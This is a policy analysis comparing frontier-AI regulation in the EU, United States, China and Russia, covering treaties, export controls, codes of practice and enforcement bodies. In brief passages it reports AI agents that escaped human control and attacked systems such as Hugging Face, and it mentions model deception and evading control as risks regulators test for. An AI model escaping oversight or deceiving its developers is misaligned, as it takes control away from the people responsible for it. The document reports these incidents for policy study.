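Few governments can expect to have a frontier developer of their own, but many want some control over the AI in their ministries, banks and power grids. Russia's law offers a way to get it without building a model from scratch. A government can let local companies adapt an open foreign model, require local ownership and data storage, and reserve sensitive work for models it approves. It can replace Russia's list of values with its own. A short statute could cover all this, and the government would need far fewer technical staff than the EU needs to evaluate frontier models.

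The national category is the most useful part of this template. A rule that accepted only fully domestic models would leave most countries with nothing to buy, but they can build on open models from China. Russia can also show other governments how to phase in such a policy, since it dropped an outright ban and gave existing systems until 2032.

Russia can promote the idea in BRICS, a group of emerging economies that also includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa. It can also do so in the Eurasian Economic Union, a common market with Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan in which Russia has by far the largest economy. If the other members agreed, common rules in the union on buying or certifying AI could give Russia's categories legal force beyond its borders.

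Russia could also extend its influence through language. *Sovereign Intelligence*, an analysis from a Ukrainian group critical of Moscow, describes the emphasis on Russian and other languages of the former Soviet states as an attempt to keep influence over information in the region. A Russian model that worked well in Kazakh or Armenian could spread Moscow's choices about content to countries that never copied its law. But an Armenian company can also download Alibaba's Qwen and adapt it without Russian help.

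### Why frontier developers can mostly ignore Russia

Even if this template spread widely, it would probably do little to change how companies train and test the most capable models. Russia has no domestic frontier developer to regulate. Its market also gives it little leverage over foreign developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not officially offer their services there and would lose little if Moscow excluded them. Some Russians use the products anyway. For example, Life.ru, which receives funding from the digital ministry, illustrated its article on the new rules with an image it made in ChatGPT.

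Chinese developers of open models have a different reason not to worry. Alibaba does not need Russian approval to publish Qwen's weights, while a Russian company that adapts them must seek national status. Moscow would also have little leverage to demand an extra safety test from Alibaba, because most of Russia's own industry depends on it as a supplier.

The law also offers little to a government worried about catastrophic risks. It requires security measures for approved models but does not specify them, and it sets no test for whether a model can help build weapons or escape human control. Kasperskaya criticized the bill for "fundamentally ignoring security issues" and leaving citizens almost without protection. Her company sells information security products, so she has an interest in stricter rules, but the law's short list of duties supports her first point.

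The government could add demanding tests in later rules, much as China's regulator could add them to its filing process. The Institute for System Programming could then examine models for dangerous capabilities as well as values. Under the present scheme, though, the tests would apply only to companies that wanted Russian status, and a developer that disliked them could still offer its model to the public without applying.

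## Why there might be no single leader

The four jurisdictions regulate AI for such different reasons that perhaps none of them will lead the others. Some people expect the rules to stay divided into blocs as a result. Others expect the decisive rules to come from an agreement among states, which no single government would control.

### What governments want from AI law

CERRE compares governments' approaches to AI by asking three questions:

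1. What does the government want most? Its aims may include preventing harm, protecting fundamental rights, promoting innovation, building up industry, managing AI's effects on society, and protecting national security.
2. How does it use its two levers? It can control AI directly, mainly through regulation. It can also use tools such as competition law to change how much power private companies have.
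3. Does it want common rules with other countries and, if so, with which ones?

All four jurisdictions have all of these aims to some degree, but they differ over which aim they put first when two conflict. Suppose a developer wants to release a model before outside experts have finished testing it. An official who cares most about preventing harm would make the developer wait, while one who believes the country is in a race would be tempted to allow the release.

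CERRE finds that China combines strong state control with companies that serve the state's goals. The EU regulates powerful companies that remain separate from it. The US federal government has moved closer to China's approach, because the US AI Action Plan of 2025 treats energy, chips, data centres and models together as a national asset in a race. "Middle powers" such as Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore have less room to act, since most leading developers are outside their jurisdiction. These countries have mostly relied on guidance and existing laws.

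Common AI rules are unlikely because governments disagree about how far to harmonise them. The United States wants other countries to adopt American systems, hardware and standards. China wants global governance under the UN but does not expressly call for the same rules everywhere. The middle powers want harmonisation most, because their citizens bear the risks of AI while foreign companies may receive much of the benefit.

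CERRE's treatment of private power is less convincing. It describes private power in China as dispersed, despite the country's very large technology companies, on the grounds that the state can direct them. Its scale therefore measures both market concentration and companies' independence. CERRE also leaves out Russia, which wants state control but has no comparable companies. Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that supported the project. They might welcome its advice that the EU aim for moderate state control, but probably not its advice to use competition law to spread private power more widely.

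Governments may also compete to write the rules because leadership brings prestige. Mokry and Gurol (2024), in *Competing ambitions regarding the global governance of artificial intelligence*, studied how China, the United States and the EU presented AI governance. They found that all three felt a need to position themselves in a race to lead on AI regulation. All three made many proposals, but concrete ideas for coordinating their rules seemed to be a lower priority. Mokry and Gurol warn that this competition could further fragment international institutions. They wrote before Trump returned to office and the United States turned against global rules, but governments have launched several more initiatives since.

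Some evidence suggests the division may not last. According to the University of Turku, the EU, the United States and China all focus their rules on riskier uses of AI and are moving towards labelling AI-generated content. Singh (2026), in *Global cooperation on AI governance under way*, considers the situation "not nearly as bleak" as talk of a two-country race suggests.

However, this convergence doesn't extend far into the rules for frontier models. Three governments can call their laws "risk-based" while worrying about different risks. A Chinese official may be most concerned about a chatbot's political answers, and a Californian official about whether it helps someone build a weapon. A developer could label its videos the same way for both and still have to run different tests for each.

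### The Council of Europe's convention

An agreement among states could overcome this division. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries separate from the EU, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories as of late October 2026, including the EU, the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan.

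The convention is not yet in force. Five signatories must ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, according to Eunews. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October (Council of Europe, *Recent Changes for Treaties*, 2026). The convention then still needed three more ratifications, at least two of them from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. It will take effect at the start of the month after a three-month wait following the fifth ratification. For example, a fifth ratification on 15 December 2026 would bring it into force on 1 April 2027.

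The Council of the European Union's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains the text of a convention that each party must apply to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a party may either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the principles and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would meet this obligation through the AI Act.

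Parties must have measures to identify and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider whether to ban certain uses of AI. Within two years of joining, each party reports to a conference of all the parties on what it has done. The conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but its listed tasks do not include fining governments or companies.

The convention would change little for frontier developers. Parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security, and it excludes national defence altogether. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory that kept a powerful model to itself would therefore mostly fall outside the convention.

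China has not signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, and Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed a landmark global AI treaty* noted Russia's absence in 2024. The Council had expelled Russia in March 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. Any country can join the convention if it agrees to comply, but the other parties may restrict the role of a state that lost its Council membership for seriously violating the Council's principles.

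### China's organisation and the United Nations

China has founded a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). The signatories include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Laos and Indonesia, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

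Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, signed the agreement on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). On 6 November, China's legislature voted to ratify it, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

WAICO's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, help different systems work together and support open-source AI, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, an association of communications authorities in former Soviet states. These functions do not include inspecting laboratories or punishing developers. But WAICO could help China lead through standards. If members adopted Chinese tests for AI agents, for example, companies selling in those countries would have a reason to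 use those tests.

The two memberships overlap slightly, so the blocs may not be fixed. Georgia has signed both agreements. Armenia shares a common market with Russia, but it signed the Council of Europe's convention in January 2026 and was not among the six RCC members that helped found WAICO.

Almost every country belongs to the United Nations, but its new AI bodies can only study and discuss the technology, not impose duties on states or companies. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set the terms for an independent scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel produced a preliminary report in July 2026, which could give governments a shared set of facts.

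China supports both UN bodies and has suggested that WAICO could complement them, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. But in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to take central control of AI. A year later 20 countries, including Canada, called for stronger oversight, while the United States again rejected regulation, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

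According to CERRE, the UN route has a further weakness because governments do the negotiating, but private companies in a few countries build most of the technology and do not necessarily take part.

### Talks between the United States and China

An agreement between the United States and China alone could cover most frontier AI developers. The two governments held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was a political one about military policy and placed no obligations on AI companies.

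Xi told Trump in South Korea in autumn 2025 that their countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI and other fields. Concordia AI reports that the American side did not acknowledge discussing AI and that both governments' accounts focused on trade. China then put AI on the agenda for the 2026 summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen.

Anthropic's Mythos, a model with dangerous cyberattack capabilities, gave the two governments a more urgent reason to talk in 2026. Analysts at Geopolitechs discussed whether the model might restart the safety dialogue. But the two governments do not yet have an agreement that requires frontier developers to test models or report incidents.

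### Proposals from Brussels, London and Ottawa

The EU has renewed its push for a global AI pact since the American midterm elections, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Brussels had failed to persuade Trump and hopes a weaker president will make agreement more likely. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the bloc was pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

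Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The G20 is a promising venue because all four jurisdictions belong to it, but it works by consensus, so any of them could block or weaken the text. G20 declarations are also political commitments that courts cannot enforce.

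Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 3 December that something needed to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). He had discussed an AI safety organisation with foreign counterparts in September (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). If the G7 created the board on its own, China and Russia would have no seat.

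The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, once chaired. That board coordinates financial regulators, and its recommendations have legal force only where national authorities adopt them. A technology board built the same way could agree on tests or reporting forms quickly, without waiting for parliaments to ratify a treaty, but national regulators would have to enforce them.

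| Route | European Union | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Ratified in May 2026 | Signed in 2024, not ratified | Not signed | Not signed |
| WAICO | Not a member | Not a member | Host; ratified in November 2026 | Founding member |
| UN panel and dialogue | Sees the UN as one route to a pact | Rejects global governance of AI | Supports both bodies | Can join the dialogue as a UN member |
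| US–China talks | No seat | Took part in 2024; did not acknowledge discussing AI in 2025 | Took part in 2024; open to cooperation | No seat |
| EU's proposed global pact | Sponsor | Trump not persuaded | Prefers a central role for the UN | Outside the G7; belongs to the G20 and UN |
| Manchester Compact | G20 member; wants a global deal | G20 member; opposes "robust regulation" | G20 member; says humans must control AI | G20 member; wary of foreign control over its AI |
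| Technology Stability Board | Campaigners want it to give support | G7 member; hostile to central control by international bodies | Outside the G7 | Outside the G7 |

### Why governments might agree

Governments that disagree about free speech or trade may still share an interest in keeping control of AI. At the UN in September 2025, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called for AI to stay under human control at all times. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, used almost the same words when he proposed the Manchester Compact. Governments can easily support such a broad phrase, though, because each can decide for itself what losing control would mean.

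A more practical reason is that AI incidents can cross borders. In 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped human control hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Virkkunen warned that such incidents are often international and likely to happen again. Three civil society groups say in an open letter, also covered by Uuk, that AI systems attacked European computer systems in loss-of-control incidents.

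The European Commission had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and where they had affected the EU. An agreement to share incident reports could give regulators this information sooner. It would also be one of the easier agreements to reach because the EU and California already require companies to report some incidents. Under TC260 guidelines in China, which sort AI emergencies into four levels of severity, companies should notify regulators of significant ones.

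Officials would still have to agree on what counts as an incident. The Chinese guidelines cover harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks but do not mention loss of control. California's definition includes some kinds of deception by a model. A common list might begin with attacks on computer systems, which both cover to some extent.

### Why they might not

Limits on development would be much harder to agree on than incident reports because governments would need to check that others were obeying the limits. If a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁷ operations, for example, satellite images could reveal a large data centre but not whether its chips were being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Inspectors would need records from inside the building, and a rival government might see their visits as espionage.

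Even the EU has trouble checking companies that are subject to its own law. The open letter asks the EU to develop ways to verify what developers declare about themselves, including how much compute they have used. A treaty would need at least as much verification, and between governments that trust each other less.

Rivalry makes the problem worse by raising the reward for cheating. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a government would gain 10 points from breaking a treaty unnoticed and lose 20 if caught. It has an incentive to cheat if the chance of being caught is below one in three. If it believes winning the AI race is worth 100 points and the penalty stays the same, the treaty deters it only when that chance exceeds about 83%. Weak inspections might therefore be enough for an ordinary trade agreement but fail to deter cheating on an AI treaty.

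American opposition is the most immediate obstacle. On 19 November 2026 Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen hopes that working with the new Congress will open a discussion of global governance. Congress can pass a domestic law, but only the president can negotiate and ratify a treaty, with the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Unless Trump changes his mind, a binding treaty that includes the United States is therefore unlikely before his term ends in January 2029.

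Russia and China would probably object to strong enforcement. Putin objects to a foreign "off switch", so he is unlikely to accept an international body that could suspend a Russian model. China proposes more international cooperation than Russia does, but it would probably not want inspectors in its laboratories, because they might learn how far American chip controls had set its developers back.

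### Does national law have to come first?

Sceptics of the treaty route argue that governments usually need laws of their own before an international agreement can work. The Council of Europe's convention supports this argument. The EU could explain how it would apply the treaty to companies because it already had the AI Act. The United States signed on the same day but has no comparable federal statute for applying it. CERRE says that states would likewise have to ratify and implement any legal instrument that came out of UN discussions.

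Negotiators can also learn from national laws what works. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing ozone-damaging chemicals in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out such chemicals worldwide. By the time the talks began, American companies had experience with substitutes and a reason to want foreign competitors to follow similar rules. Companies that already report AI incidents in California might likewise support a treaty that holds their foreign competitors to similar rules.

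But an international agreement can also come before national law. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and passed the law to carry it out the following year. Burnham appears to want international principles on AI before a dedicated British bill, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). That order makes sense for a country that worries about burdening its own companies while foreign rivals remain unregulated. If every government waited for the others to regulate first, an agreement might be the only way for all of them to start.

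The EU, California and China have already begun regulating frontier AI, so treaty negotiators could borrow from existing rules. They could take the definition of a serious incident from the EU's AI Act, reporting deadlines from New York or severity levels from China's TC260. Each choice would spare one government from rewriting its law and require the others to change theirs. A treaty could therefore extend one jurisdiction's lead even if the text presented that jurisdiction's rules as shared.

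## Does market access or home jurisdiction move developers more

No treaty yet binds frontier developers, so they answer to individual governments. The case for EU leadership rests on the EU's control over access to its market, while the case for American leadership rests on US control over companies based there. Companies rarely admit which law caused a decision, but their conduct since 2023 gives some evidence.

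### What each government could take away

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based in California, although Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is based in London. China's DeepSeek and Alibaba are based in Hangzhou. The best-known EU developer is France's Mistral AI.

Few developers disclose how much they earn in Europe. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's listing documents. The EU's share must be smaller, because that third also includes Britain, Asia and other foreign markets. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported 29% of its 2024 revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising.

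If a developer earned 15% of its revenue in the EU, losing that market would each year cost it five times the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover. A home government could threaten all of the developer's revenue by stopping it from offering its models to anyone. The EU can therefore hurt an American developer badly, but it probably can't put one out of business.

### Who signed the EU's code

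The Code of Practice is voluntary, so signatures show which companies wanted good relations with Brussels. The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The total has fallen since August 2025, when Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories, but all the large developers that Kroet named are still on the list.

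| Developer | Code of Practice | Own safety framework in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed in full | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) |
| Anthropic | Signed in full | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 (May 2025) |
| Google | Signed in full | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 (September 2025) |
| xAI | Safety and security chapter only | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) |
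| Meta | Refused | Frontier AI Framework, version 1.1 (July 2025) |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | Not signed | None listed by the Future of Life Institute |

Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act (Euronews, 2025). xAI said it supported AI safety (The Standard, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*) but criticised the rest of the Code for "overreach" (TechInformed).

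By August 2026, however, Meta had joined about 190 organisations in signing a separate, narrower EU code on marking AI-generated content, according to *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. A company can add such marks without changing how it trains or tests a model, which may explain why Meta found this code easier to accept.

Signing the Code may not have required companies to change much. Anthropic wrote that the Code advanced values the company had long championed. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* describes signing as reinforcing measures the company had pioneered over several years. Companies like to present themselves this way, but if these accounts are accurate, the long list of American signatories is weak evidence of European leverage.

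Companies also do not always prefer what their own government proposes. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted the voluntary accord that Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign (Stan, *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, 2026), although both had signed the EU's Code. Meta's choices fit a company that dislikes outside supervision, since the American accord lets companies "police themselves" (Euronews, *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves*, 2026).

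### Did the law change their safety practices?

The leading companies wrote safety frameworks before any law required them to. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework later that year, more than a year and a half before the EU's Code appeared.

Researchers could therefore compare the Code with existing practice almost immediately. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, matched the Code's safety measures to companies' existing practices. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared the Code with the frameworks of five American developers. The versions it used from OpenAI and Anthropic predate the final Code. Those from Google, xAI and Meta came later, so the Code could have influenced them, though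 Meta updated its framework only four days after the Code was published and refused to sign the Code four days after that.

The laws prompted companies to write new documents. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (December 2025) presented a Frontier Compliance Framework less than two weeks before that act (SB 53) took effect. The company describes this as its framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and may go beyond the law or differ from it, according to Anthropic's page on its commitments.

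OpenAI followed in May 2026 with a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices align with California's law and the EU's Code. OpenAI (2026) calls its older Preparedness Framework the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including through internal practices the law does not require.

Both companies have separated what the law requires of them from what they promise voluntarily, rather than presenting separate policies for Europe and California. SB 53 gives them a reason to do this, because it penalizes large developers for breaking their own frameworks. A company that puts its more ambitious promises in another document may reduce its legal risk, and could later weaken those promises with less to fear from California's attorney general.

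The timing of Anthropic's document suggests that California had more influence. The EU's duties for model providers had applied since August 2025, but Anthropic introduced its compliance framework as California's deadline approached. However, published documents probably understate the EU's influence. California makes large developers publish their frameworks, whereas much of what a developer prepares under the EU's Code goes to the AI Office. The Commission may therefore have unpublished evidence that a company added a test because of the Code.

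The EU also supplies more of the detail. For example, the Code commits developers to assign responsibility for systemic risks at every level of the company. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, which the research organisation METR wrote for a hypothetical developer, draws primarily on the Code's safety chapter and secondarily on California's SB 53 and on elements that existing company policies share. A company writing one document for both jurisdictions would sensibly start from the Code, then check that the document also satisfied SB 53.

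### The models that Washington switched off

The clearest test of home jurisdiction came on 12 June 2026, when US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were under export controls. The controls covered all locations outside the United States and all foreign persons, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The order went further than the Biden administration's withdrawn rule on exporting weights, because it cut off people who merely used the models.

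Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 that afternoon and announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer, even though it thought the government was wrong. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials had given only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. The technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws, which the company said other public models could also do. Anthropic warned that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

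Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that the Commerce Department later lifted the controls and access began to return on 1 July. An American order had kept Europeans from using two of the world's most advanced models for nearly three weeks. By September, the Commission had only raised the possibility of a recall.

This is strong evidence that a home government can move a developer quickly and against its will, but weaker evidence for American leadership in regulation. The order did not set a safety standard for Anthropic to meet, and it gave other developers little guidance on how to test their own models. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that let the government vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but only if developers volunteered, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has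 taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a legal process "grounded in technical facts".

Using this power may also weaken it, because foreign customers start looking for suppliers that Washington can't cut off. At the G7 summit that month, French President Emmanuel Macron warned Trump and AI executives that an overnight shutdown would hurt the AI companies as well as their European customers. Huxiu reports that European companies are turning to Chinese models partly because of this risk. Lower prices also attract them. The Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to a DeepSeek model, so some customers might have left anyway.

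### Products that reached Europe late

Companies have often delayed or withheld AI products in Europe. These cases show that European law affects business decisions, but most involved laws other than the AI Act.

| Product | What happened | Law involved |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI blocked users in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023 after an order from the country's data protection authority | Data protection |
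| Google's Bard chatbot | Reached the EU in July 2023, about four months after the United States and Britain | Data protection |
| Meta AI assistant | Meta postponed the European launch in June 2024 and began it in March 2025 | Data protection |
| Meta's Llama models that can read images | Meta withheld them from companies and individuals based in the EU in 2024 | Meta blamed unpredictable regulation; its main concern was reportedly data protection |
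| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Reached the EU in spring 2025, about five months after the United States | Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms |
| Meta's Muse agent | Reached the EU in December 2026, three months after the United States | No legal reason reported |

The first five delays began before the AI Act's duties for model providers applied in August 2025. Companies and regulators usually blamed data protection and competition law, though fear of the AI Act may also have played some part. A study covered in Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) suggests that data protection still matters.

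Companies also have reasons to exaggerate how much regulation delays their launches. Blaming regulation puts pressure on lawmakers and sounds better than admitting that the product was not ready in enough languages. Apple, for instance, was publicly fighting EU competition rules when it blamed them for the delay of its AI features.

Muse is the most useful recent case because it launched after the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. It is a personal agent that can make bookings and carry out other tasks for its users. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the agent's arrival in the EU on 7 December 2026. *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it reached the United States on 8 September and Britain two weeks before the EU.

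Britain is outside the AI Act, yet its users waited about 11 weeks for Muse, compared with about 13 for EU users. The Act therefore seems to explain at most two weeks of the EU's wait. British data protection law resembles the EU's, so it could have slowed both launches. Meta may also have wanted to test the agent on Americans before arranging shops and travel partners elsewhere. Although Meta refused to sign the EU's Code, it still chose to enter the EU market, where it remains bound by the Act.

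### When a company can make a separate European version

The Brussels effect depends partly on how hard it is to offer different versions of a product in different markets, and that difficulty varies with the part of the product a rule covers.

Security is the hardest practice for a developer to vary by jurisdiction. A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, so strong protection at a data centre in Frankfurt achieves little if another copy sits on a poorly protected server in Virginia. The company has to protect every copy to the standard it wants for the most valuable one.

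Training is also hard to vary by country, because a refusal a model learns in training is part of the weights used everywhere. A content filter is usually a separate program, so a company can apply one filter to accounts in Paris and another to accounts in Chicago.

A testing requirement in one market can change what developers sell in others, even if it delays only the local launch. Suppose the EU required a two-week test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The developer could still release the model in the United States during those two weeks, so the rule might delay only the European launch. But the developer would need to run the test only once, and the result would apply in every country. If the test revealed a serious danger and the developer retrained the model to remove it, it would have little reason to keep selling Americans the dangerous version.

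Many of the products that arrived late in Europe involved user-facing features or personal data, which a company can handle country by country. Those delays are therefore little evidence of whether the AI Act's safety duties can change a model worldwide.

Rules from a developer's home government can be indivisible too. The June order applied to foreign nationals wherever they lived. A company can usually tell which country a user is connecting from, but not the user's nationality, so Anthropic concluded that it had to turn the models off for everyone, including Americans. If the order had covered only users in foreign countries, the company could probably have kept serving customers at home.

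### Developers that give their models away

Both kinds of leverage are weaker when a developer publishes its weights. A company in Munich can download a Chinese model and run it on its own computers, so the developer has no account to close and no subscription revenue to lose. If the Commission ordered a recall, the developer could take down its own download page, but copies would remain on other people's machines.

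Chinese developers have shown little interest in the EU's voluntary rules. None appears on the Commission's list of signatories to the Code, and the Chinese developers of large models also did not sign the code on marking AI-generated content. Huxiu found only one Chinese-funded company among that code's signatories, the computer maker Lenovo. Europeans still use Chinese models. Siemens, for example, is building Alibaba's Qwen into its software for managing industrial products.

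The Chinese companies still have legal duties, since the AI Act exempts open models only in part. But the EU would find it difficult to enforce those duties against a company with few assets in Europe. It has more leverage over businesses such as Siemens, which have offices, contracts and reputations in Europe. It can require them to label AI output or to stop using an unsafe product. Large customers could then ask Alibaba for better documentation, though they can't easily make it retrain a model.

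A licence is a weak substitute for control over access. When Meta withheld its Llama models from the EU, it excluded companies and individuals based there in the licence terms. The exclusion gave law-abiding businesses a reason not to use the models, but it could not technically prevent someone from obtaining a copy elsewhere.

The Chinese government has much more control, provided it acts before a release. Huxiu argues that China's export controls put its developers in a difficult position: if they try to expand in Europe, Beijing might restrict the export of their best model weights, while if they stay out of EU codes, they could face higher compliance costs and have less say over the rules.

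Open weights therefore give a developer's home jurisdiction more influence relative to market access. This does little to help the United States, because the developers are Chinese and American chip controls do not govern whether they give their models away.

### What would settle the dispute

The evidence so far suggests that home jurisdiction moves developers faster and more forcefully than market access does. No European decision about a frontier model has matched the June shutdown. The two are much closer in their effect on everyday safety work, because the companies started that work themselves and now use the same documents to answer both California and the EU.

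The most informative case would be one where the EU asked for something that no American authority required. Suppose the AI Office told a Californian developer to test whether its model could evade human control, which the developer had not planned to do. If the company changed the model's training or postponed its worldwide release because of the result, that would be good evidence that market access moves developers. If it withheld the model from Europe and released it unchanged everywhere else, the EU would have controlled its own market but not what the developer did elsewhere.

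The opposite case would be just as useful. Congress might override the state laws without replacing their safety duties, while the AI Act stayed in force. Researchers could then compare the companies' safety frameworks before and after. If developers kept the same testing and reporting practices for all their models, and their records showed they did so to comply with the AI Act, European law would be maintaining the standard. If they dropped those practices everywhere except where the EU could check, American law had been influencing them more.

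## Which authorities can check and punish frontier developers

Officials need to find out what a developer is doing, whatever leverage their government has over it. The European Commission's AI Office has the broadest powers to examine a frontier model, but so far it has mostly asked developers questions. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has punished AI companies far more often, though for missing labels and unlawful content rather than for dangerous capabilities.

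| Authority | Staff and money | Power to demand documents or test a model | Power to stop a release | Known penalties under its AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Office | More than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit | Both, including access to weights and source code | Yes, within the EU | None for model providers |
| California: attorney general | Large department, but SB 53 created no special unit | Documents, by subpoena or in a lawsuit; SB 53 adds no power to test | None in SB 53 | None |
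| New York: office in the Department of Financial Services | Developers contribute to its costs | Filings and incident reports; can write rules requiring more disclosure | No express power | None; not yet in force |
| China: CAC | National and local offices | Both, before launch and afterwards | Yes, for public services in mainland China | Warnings, undisclosed penalties and removal from app stores |
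| Russia: digital ministry and other agencies | No known AI unit | Examination of models whose developers seek approval | No, but can refuse approved status | None; the law sets none |

### Who does the checking

Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that most of the office's safety staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In August 2026 the office sent questions to more than 30 companies. It has little more than one safety staff member for each of them, although not all of the companies have models with systemic risk.

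The office can also call on outside bodies. The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts, including specialists in measuring compute, according to the European Commission. It held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, the difficulty of monitoring them and AI that improves itself. A simple majority of the panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra since at least September, Cornelißen reports.

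The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on when evaluating it. The Commission may demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and may make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the company could see which dangers the officials were looking for and prepare its answers.

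California's attorney general heads a department with several thousand employees. Its lawyers can subpoena a company's records under the state's general investigative powers, but SB 53 doesn't let them order a developer to open a model for testing. To win a penalty, they have to persuade a court that the company broke the law. If the case depended on whether the company had run a safety test properly, they would probably need to hire experts.

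New York put its new office in a department that already supervises banks and licenses cryptocurrency businesses. For years, the department has required financial firms to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline the RAISE Act sets for AI developers. Its staff therefore know how to handle urgent reports from companies, but they probably can't tell whether a model has deceived its developer.

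The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can test a chatbot before launch and inspect the provider later. Under Article 19 of the Interim Measures on generative AI, providers must explain where their training data came from and how their algorithms work, and give inspectors technical help. Local officials handle much of the enforcement. The notice introducing the CAC's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) went to the internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities of every province.

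Russia's planned examination of models is voluntary, so officials could not use it to check or punish a developer that does not apply. The communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, can block websites under older laws. Blocking a foreign chatbot would keep it from ordinary Russian users but would not show whether it was safe.

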